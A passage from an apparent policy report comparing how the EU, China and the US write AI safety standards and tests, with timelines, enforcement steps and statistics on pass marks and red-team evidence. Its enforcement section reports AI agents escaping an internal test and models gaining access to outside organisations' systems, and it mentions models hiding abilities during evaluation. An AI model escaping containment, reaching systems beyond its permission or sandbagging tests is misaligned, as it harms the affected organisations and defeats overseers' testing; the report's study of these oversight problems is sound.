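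If California wins its suit, the judge will have to decide what counts as adequate testing. The order could require specific isolation or monitoring measures, perhaps taken from a NIST document or a consensus standard. Those measures would then be mandatory for OpenAI but still voluntary for its competitors.

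## What happened when the EU tied a binding law to consensus standards?

The European Union planned the link between law and standards instead of leaving it to a court. The AI Act sets general duties, and before they took effect, a committee was supposed to explain in detail how to meet them. The committee missed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems, so the EU postponed those duties. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the European Commission had not requested a standard by October 2026. Companies use a voluntary code of practice instead.

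### A general duty and a detailed text

High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI for robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to test the software against metrics and thresholds the company has defined beforehand. It does not specify how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject.

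The EU borrowed this arrangement from its product safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. For AI, the Commission requests the detailed standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. Experts join JTC 21, the two organizations' joint AI committee, through a national body.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the next steps. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the standard then carries the presumption of conformity.

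*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe and calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

For some products, the standards also affect who checks compliance. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also followed standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. Otherwise, it has to pay for an outside assessment.

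### Forty-one months to the first standard

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records both missed deadlines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
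| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures and release a draft on quality management for comment |
| June 2026 | They approve the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
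| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The Parliament's timeline dates EN 18286 to October 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced the publication on 30 July. The standard's legal status changed in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date its citation took effect.

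EN 18286 is a management standard that covers how a company organises the development of its AI systems, what it documents and how it controls changes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new text. Other standards cover how accurate our recruitment company's ranking must be, and all of them were still in development in October.

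### Why the committee was late

The timetable was optimistic from the start. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, although a single ISO or IEC standard usually takes 24 to 36. It also sent its request more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the committee began writing standards for a law whose wording was still changing. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on what the Commission's own research centre expected of the standards, came out only after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

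The subject is also unusually broad. Standards that apply across sectors have to suit both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no single error rate is right for both. The committee can either write a general procedure for choosing a threshold, which leaves the hardest decision to the company, or set thresholds for each use, which would take far more work and give its members much more to disagree about.

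In a newsletter post written before any of the standards were ready, Adam Leon Smith adds three explanations: the standards bodies had limited resources, JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and the Commission wanted standards in areas where no state of the art existed.

CEN and CENELEC's emergency measures suggest that the delays came partly from a shortage of people to write the text, despite the committee's size. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment before each draft went out for public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft would skip the formal vote and any comments would wait for the next edition, so a flaw spotted during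 the enquiry could stay in the standard until then.

Fundamental rights make agreement harder still. Engineers know how to test for the shocks and fires that a standard for electrical plugs has to prevent, but a standard for recruitment software has to deal with discrimination. It might require the software to select men and women at the same rate, or to make mistakes about them at the same rate, and often no system can do both. Choosing between these is partly political. International standards offer limited help because they usually define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people.

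The Commission's legal review probably explains less of the delay, at least for the first standard. About 29 of the 41 months passed before the draft went out for public comment, which CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* dates to 30 October 2025. Comments and approval took about eight months, and the final review and citation took about four. But Commission officials also look for legal problems during the drafting, and their objections may have caused delays that these dates do not show. They have reason to be careful, because in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over construction materials, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law.

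The novelty of AI cannot be the whole explanation either. Smith points out that the revision of the European standard for cement, an old technology, has gone on for over a decade. Consensus among many interests can be slow even when everyone understands the product. For AI, the most convincing explanation is that too few people were drafting standards on too many subjects, under a deadline set without allowing for either problem.

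### Moving the deadline

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment postponed them.

This amendment is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the text on 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval the same day. Parliament's timeline instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

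| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Particular uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble lists missing standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as causes. Even if every standard had been finished on time, many countries might still have had nobody ready to enforce the law. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, 第一财经 reported, although the deadline had been August 2025.

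The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, with final dates in case they never arrived. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, and a slow standards committee cannot delay the law again unless legislators agree to another amendment.

The postponement also has a lasting effect. The Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. If our recruitment company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. A competitor that launches the same software in January 2028 has to comply. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

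EN 18286 already gives a presumption of conformity with duties that don't apply until December 2027. The schedule for the remaining standards is tighter than the new dates suggest. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have them available by the end of 2026. If the Commission takes as long over them as it did over the first, companies would have perhaps eight months to put them into practice before the recruitment rules apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given the EU more time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't reduce those demands.

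### A code of practice instead of a standard

None of the ten requested standards covers general-purpose models. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols", but no European standard supplies any, and the EU uses the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a substitute.

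The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, started the drafting in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts published three drafts, collected comments on each and decided what to change. Participants had no vote, so the experts could settle disputes themselves. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

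The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the last one. It names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each of these risks, the developer has to:

- run state-of-the-art evaluations, and try hard enough to bring out everything the model can do, including abilities it might hide during a test
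- have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model as well
- compare the results with risk levels that it defined in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable
- report its assessment to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. Because few people know how to test frontier models, developers may be able to use the second exception quite often.

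As in California, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But the Code requires it to define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do. The invented Company B's vague promise would not satisfy the Code, while Company A's numerical limit would come much closer.

Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

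Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still requires it to evaluate any model with systemic risk and to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory can point to the Code instead, and the Commission may take the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Even so, the Code protects a company less than a harmonised standard would. According to Regulation 2026/1744, codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. If OpenAI followed the Code fully and the AI Office still considered a biological weapons test too weak, OpenAI could cite the Code as evidence, but the AI Office would not have to overcome a legal presumption in OpenAI's favour. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

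The weaker status lets the AI Office ask why a developer still uses old evaluation methods after better ones become available, even if the Code has not changed. But companies also know less about what will satisfy the Office.

### The AI Office starts to enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

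The office that has to use these powers is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process first-hand. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had contacted more than 30 developers, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency,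 according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack made the safety questions urgent. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

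In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links these requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

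*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The Commission could argue that weak controls in a company's laboratory are evidence about the models it already sells in Europe. The Commission will probably need to settle the point soon. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

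None of these accounts mentions a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a withdrawn model. That is not surprising after four months, since the AI Office normally has to gather information before it can impose anything. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, for example by isolating its tests better, the Commission can also take the less drastic step of making that promise legally binding. The developer would then have to keep a specific commitment on safety testing, even if CEN and CENELEC had not yet written a standard.

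## Which route is faster?

TC260 published a text for testing chatbots eight months after its drafters began work. CEN and CENELEC took 29 months to reach a public draft of their first standard for the AI Act. State direction looks much faster on these figures, but TC260's text was an interim document that needed no outside approval, while the European draft was already part of a formal procedure.

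### Four clocks

A route's speed can be measured by how long it takes to produce a text that companies can use, a formal standard, a binding duty, and a revision. The table gives the first three in months from when the drafters started or received their instructions. The start dates are June 2023 for China's generative AI standard, May 2023 for EN 18286, September 2024 for the EU's Code of Practice, and June 2026 for the classified American benchmark.

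The review date is often the only guide to when a standard will be revised. Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle* gives a review period of five years for ISO standards and three for technical specifications. Standards Norway's *Prosjektstyring i komitéarbeidet* (2020), a training handout, gives a maximum of five years for European standards. A committee can revise a standard sooner, but it doesn't have to. Blank cells in the table mean the time is unknown.

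| Instrument | First usable text | Formal standard | Binding duty | Revision | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese generative AI standard (GB/T 45654) | 8 | 22 | None from the standard itself; the duty to file began after 2 | 14, from technical document to national standard | TC260; Interim Measures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | | Published December 2023; start unknown | None | Review after 5 years | ISO/IEC; Critical Catalyst |
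| EN 18286 | 29 (draft) | 38 | 55 | Review within 5 years | European Parliament; Digital Policy Alert; Standards Norway |
| Code of Practice | 10 | None | 11, from the AI Act | | European Commission |
| US classified benchmark | 2 (secret) | None | None | | Executive Order 14409; White House |

The American figure rests on the White House's word that the agencies met their deadline.

The column for binding duties mostly reflects legislators' choices. China required companies to assess and file their services from August 2023, six months before TC260 published a text explaining how. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because the standards were missing. If it had kept the original date of 2 August 2026, companies would have had only one finished standard, which CEN-CENELEC had announced three days earlier.

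### How long standards usually take

EN 18286 missed its original deadline but took about as long as the average European harmonised standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, drafting a harmonised standard from scratch took an average of 3.1 years, or about 37 months, in 2024. EN 18286 took 38 months, while the Commission's original deadline had allowed only 23. The Commission cited the standard about two and a half months after publication, compared with an average of 1.2 years for submission and citation.

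The whole European process averaged 6.1 years, including 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare and adopt its request before drafting could start. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) says that a 2012 law was meant to reduce these delays. It helped somewhat, but the process is "still considered much too slow", according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025).

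In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines, wider use of outside specifications and a way for companies to rely on interim texts. It expects these changes to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026), which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

ISO publishes targets for its three development tracks. Standards Norway (2024) lists how long a committee has to produce the draft that goes out to all national members, and how long it has to publish the standard:

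| ISO track | Months to the draft | Months to publication | Months in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Medium | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Slow | 24 | 36 | 12 |

ISO starts counting once members have approved the project, so the initial vote comes on top.

China's official figures, 24 months for mandatory standards and 18 for recommended ones, are also limits rather than averages. SESEC reports that the authorities issued a notice on 31 December 2024 demanding strict enforcement of these limits, and that an automated system has tracked projects since the following day. Presumably too many projects had been running late. Some projects get less time. For example, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准化管理委员会关于下达2025年第五批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2025) allows 12 months for revising a test of how flame-retardant paper burns.

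China issued 4,929 national standards in 2025, 56% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026). This figure measures output, and clearing a backlog would raise it even if no standard took less time to write.

### What takes the time

Comments and ballots account for much of the time it takes to produce a standard. At ISO, they take up most of the 10 to 12 months between the draft and publication, along with translation and editing. A committee on the fast track therefore has to save nearly all its time in the writing. Dropping the final vote saves only about four weeks, since ISO's planning chart allows about 20 weeks for the last steps with that vote and 16 without it. Drafts also wait in a queue. Adam Leon Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that when EN 18286 went out for comment, it overtook a draft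 based on an ISO/IEC text that had already reached consensus but was still a few weeks from its ballot.

The effect of legal review is harder to measure. CEN and CENELEC say the extra procedures for harmonised standards are the main cause of longer timelines. Their data support this more strongly for standards based on ISO or IEC work, which drafters have to adapt to EU law. Those standards take 2.7 years to draft without the Commission's checks and 4.4 years with them, compared with 2.6 and 3.1 years for European standards written from scratch.

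Even these differences may overstate the effect of the checks, since harmonised standards probably deal with more contentious subjects than other standards. CEN and CENELEC also have an interest in blaming the Commission. They published the figures after speakers in a European Parliament discussion put the average at eight years.

The experts who write a consensus standard can spend only as much time on it as their employers allow. A government can assign its own staff or pay people to do the writing, which is one advantage of state direction, though AI companies want to hire the same few experts.

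No procedure removes disagreement about the science. A minister can give a committee a deadline, but the committee still won't know how well a trial with novices predicts what a trained chemist could do. It can only pick an answer or omit the subject, as TC260's draft national standard omitted self-replication and biological weapons.

### Does state direction explain the speed?

The choice of route explains some of the difference in speed. The fairest comparison is between formal standards, which took China 22 months and the EU 38. But 22 months is longer than ISO's fast track is meant to take. TC260's eight-month text came out sooner because it did not need SAC's approval.

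The Chinese drafters also had a narrower job. They were writing for one kind of product in one country, and many of the 31 risks concerned content that Chinese internet companies already had to censor, using keyword lists and moderators that predated their chatbots. EN 18286 sets no pass marks, which should have made it easier to write, but it has to suit every sector and cover fundamental rights.

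The United States and the EU were also quick when they bypassed the formal committees. The Code of Practice took ten months and the classified benchmark took two. Governments started both projects, as they did in China, but state direction alone does not seem to explain the speed. The Commission also started the work on EN 18286 and set a deadline, and the committee missed it twice.

A more convincing explanation is that someone could end the discussion. The experts who led the Code could settle disputes themselves, and the American agencies did not need agreement from outside government. The Commission had no such power inside JTC 21. Doing without formal procedure is not enough to make a process fast, since the open community project that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe still took more than two years.

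Five instruments are too few to settle which route is faster, but a better test began in 2026, when the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards. The first will set basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents. It is a better test because the subject is new, the drafters can copy little from censorship, and the standard has to go through the full procedure. SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) requires the drafters to consult widely and control the drafting time strictly. Under the usual limit of 24 months, they would have to submit the standard in 2028. If they meet that deadline and the standard contains concrete tests, the case for state direction will be much stronger.

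### When a test expires before it is finished

Suppose a committee takes D months to write a test for today's models, and the test no longer distinguishes one model from another V months after the committee started writing. The test is then useful for V − D months.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, gives one possible value for V, about 14 months. When Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The next table shows what would happen to a test with the same lifespan if its authors worked at the pace of each instrument.

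| Pace of writing | D (months) | Useful life if V = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| US classified benchmark | 2 | 12 months |
| TC260's technical document | 8 | 6 months |
| Code of Practice | 10 | 4 months |
| ISO's fast track | 18 | None; 4 months too late |
| Chinese national standard | 22 | None; 8 months too late |
| EN 18286 | 38 | None; 24 months too late |

A committee can delay the start of V by choosing the questions last. But ISO members vote on a complete text, and 10 to 12 months still pass between the draft and publication, so the test would have two to four months left when it is published.

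Tier 4 measures mathematical ability, not safety, and a safety test may well stay useful for longer. Almost every new car passes a basic brake test, but the test still keeps cars with bad brakes off the road. A refusal test that every leading model passes could screen out unsafe chatbots in the same way. A test of dangerous capabilities is more like FrontierMath, because once the best models all get full marks, evaluators can no longer use it to tell whether the next one is more dangerous.

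Such tests could quickly become outdated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks become four times as long in the eight months TC260 needed, and about 23 times as long in the 18 months of ISO's fast track. Trout and colleagues discuss insurers, whose risk models rely on past losses and so lag behind the technology, but a committee designing tests around last year's agents has much the same problem.

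### Revise often or write in general terms

One response is to revise the test often, which keeps it difficult. But each new edition needs another round of comments and votes, and takes up the time of the same few experts. Changing the questions also makes it harder for regulators to compare this year's models with last year's.

The other response is to leave out anything that will go out of date. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which is for providers of AI systems "irrespective of size, nature or location". The draft is about 55 pages long, and the clause on verification and validation fills roughly one page. A text this general might stay current for ten years from the start of drafting, which would leave nearly seven years of use after 38 months of writing.

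A slow committee that writes anything more specific than a management standard risks publishing it too late. This may be partly why the two consensus standards in the first table, EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, are both management standards. But under a management standard, the company has to choose the test, and the authority has to show that the company chose badly. The Code of Practice similarly stays current by asking for "state-of-the-art" evaluations.

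China's standard combines the two approaches. Its pass mark and list of 31 risks stay fixed until a formal revision, but providers update the questions every month. Adding loss of control or biological weapons to the list would therefore require a formal revision.

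## Which route produces better tests?

Of the routes compared so far, only China's includes published pass marks for chatbots, and these mostly concern offensive or illegal content. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 focus on catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control, but let developers choose the tests. Which approach is better depends on what a good safety evaluation has to do.

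### Four properties of a good test

A test should measure the harm it names, a property researchers call construct validity. Safety as a whole is probably too broad for one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench benchmark, argues that validity is manageable to assess for something narrower, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) put political requests to Chinese models in English and Chinese. Models that didn't comply usually refused outright in English but often deflected in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss much of the non-compliance in Chinese.

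A test should also give the same result when repeated. Larsen's small models changed their verdicts between runs, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repeats and rose with more. The result can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through the developer's own interface but answered all 20 through a third party.

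A test of dangerous abilities has to draw out everything the model can do, a process evaluators call elicitation, because a poor prompt may make a dangerous model look harmless.

Finally, a developer should not be able to raise the score without making the model safer. If every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers can also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's report showed its V4 model competing with American frontier models, but NIST found weaker results on several benchmarks the report left out, including one whose questions were not public.

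It is hard for a test to have all four properties at once. Secret questions are harder to game, but outsiders cannot repeat the test. Giving every model the same prompt makes the scores comparable, but the prompt may suit one model badly and hide what it can do.

### What the institutes have agreed

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, but not China. The guide builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

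Suppose such an evaluator wants to use a 200-question benchmark to measure how well a model can find software vulnerabilities. The evaluator first defines the ability precisely and checks that the questions measure it. The evaluator might then use three questions for early experiments, about 150 to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 47 or so for the final score. The evaluator must not look at those final questions earlier. China's standard does not require evaluators to hold questions back in this way.

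This precaution has a price. With 47 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. (The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark would suffer less.)

The evaluator then runs each question several times and has people check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts. The guide also calls for recording the model version, provider, settings and whether safeguards were on, and for searching the transcripts for cheating.

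Much of this is standard scientific practice, but AI researchers often neglect it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 81% covered only known, predefined risks, and just 17% distinguished between more and less severe harm.

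The network's agreement is narrower than its title suggests, because so far it gives the institutes a common method only for exam-like tests of ability. The guide leaves out the tests most directly about safety: refusal tests and other red teaming, tests of agents, studies of uplift, and evaluations of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it contains no pass marks. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

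### What each route asks developers to measure

| Instrument | Main harms | Who chooses the test | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654 (China) | Content, discrimination, violations of rights | TC260 sets the categories and sample sizes; the provider writes the questions; officials run their own tests | At least 90% acceptable answers, plus marks for refusals |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation identifies | The organisation | Its own criteria |
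| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risk levels that the developer sets in advance |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm | The developer | Whatever its published framework promises |
| US classified benchmark | Cyberattacks | Government agencies | A secret threshold |

On paper, the EU Code requires the best evidence. NAAIMES points out that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both in the laboratory and in real conditions. But two developers can satisfy the Code with different tests and different limits, so the AI Office may struggle to compare their models.

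China's standard makes providers easier to compare, since they all have the same categories and pass marks, though not the same questions. Its weakness is that an acceptable answer counts the same whatever the subject.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.9%. By this formula, the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm once in about 90,000 queries and one for sexual content once in about 110. The expected exposure differs by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. Accounting for severity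 could easily reverse the ranking, because one answer that encourages suicide may do more damage than hundreds of obscene stories.

### What 900 good answers prove

The minimum Chinese sample is 1,000 questions, and a model passes with 900 acceptable answers. If the questions are a random sample of the risky questions users ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of acceptable answers from a model that scores exactly 900 runs from about 88% to 92%. The next table gives the chance of passing for models of different quality.

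| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test is therefore good at distinguishing a model that answers acceptably 85% of the time from one that does so 95% of the time, but poor at distinguishing 89% from 91%. A model would need about 916 acceptable answers to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%. Providers can also improve their chances by repeating the test. A company whose model had a true rate of 89% would pass about 60% of the time if it drew five fresh samples and reported the best.

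Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than the choice of questions, because the provider writes them. If they are easier than the ones users ask, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Why a perfect score proves little about rare disasters

A 90% pass mark makes no sense for a test of whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, because one answer could be enough to cause a disaster. The obvious alternative is to allow no failures.

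If a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers per million requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

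In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. A regulator might think a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of harmful prompts. If the model then passes all 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the probability that the failure rate is 1% drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

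Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but about a thousand times too small for rare ones. This supports numerical pass marks for much of what China tests, but it is also a reason not to copy the method for catastrophic risks.

Regulators also have to choose a formula for estimating the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a very cautious one. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 3.9% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. The paper acknowledges that such caution could make developers retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. If a standard set a maximum failure rate but no formula, the same test results could give upper limits that differ by a factor of thirteen.

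Evaluators can learn more about rare failures from a test that better separates safe and unsafe models than from asking more questions. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a skilled attack succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attack then makes the unsafe hypothesis nine times less likely relative to the safe one. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials. But a high attack success rate does not make a test good, because an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

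*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adapts another method for AI agents, which divides a disaster into steps. Suppose an agent could cause serious damage only by completing four steps, and completes each one in 10% of the attempts that reach it. The whole sequence happens once in 10,000 attempts, but evaluators can estimate the success rate of each step with a few hundred runs by starting the agent partway through. The method depends on identifying the right steps, because the estimate would be far too low if the agent found a shortcut.

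### China's tests for frontier risks

Chinese state bodies have begun to test some of the risks missing from GB/T 45654. On 10 February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The first version covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. AI Safety in China reported that the second adds agents, industries such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

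CAICT has not yet tested all of this. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT announced tests of only part of the new benchmark for the first half of the year and gave no date for the rest.

CAICT showed in an earlier study that it can run demanding misuse tests. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the study evaluated 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated two models as high risk and nine as medium risk. The accompanying report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term.

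The industry ministry has a second project under way. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on 13 July that one of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts to help build a benchmark, with applications due the next day. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, so the new benchmark may well be a shared test for the existing list. None of the six topics is about weapons or loss of control.

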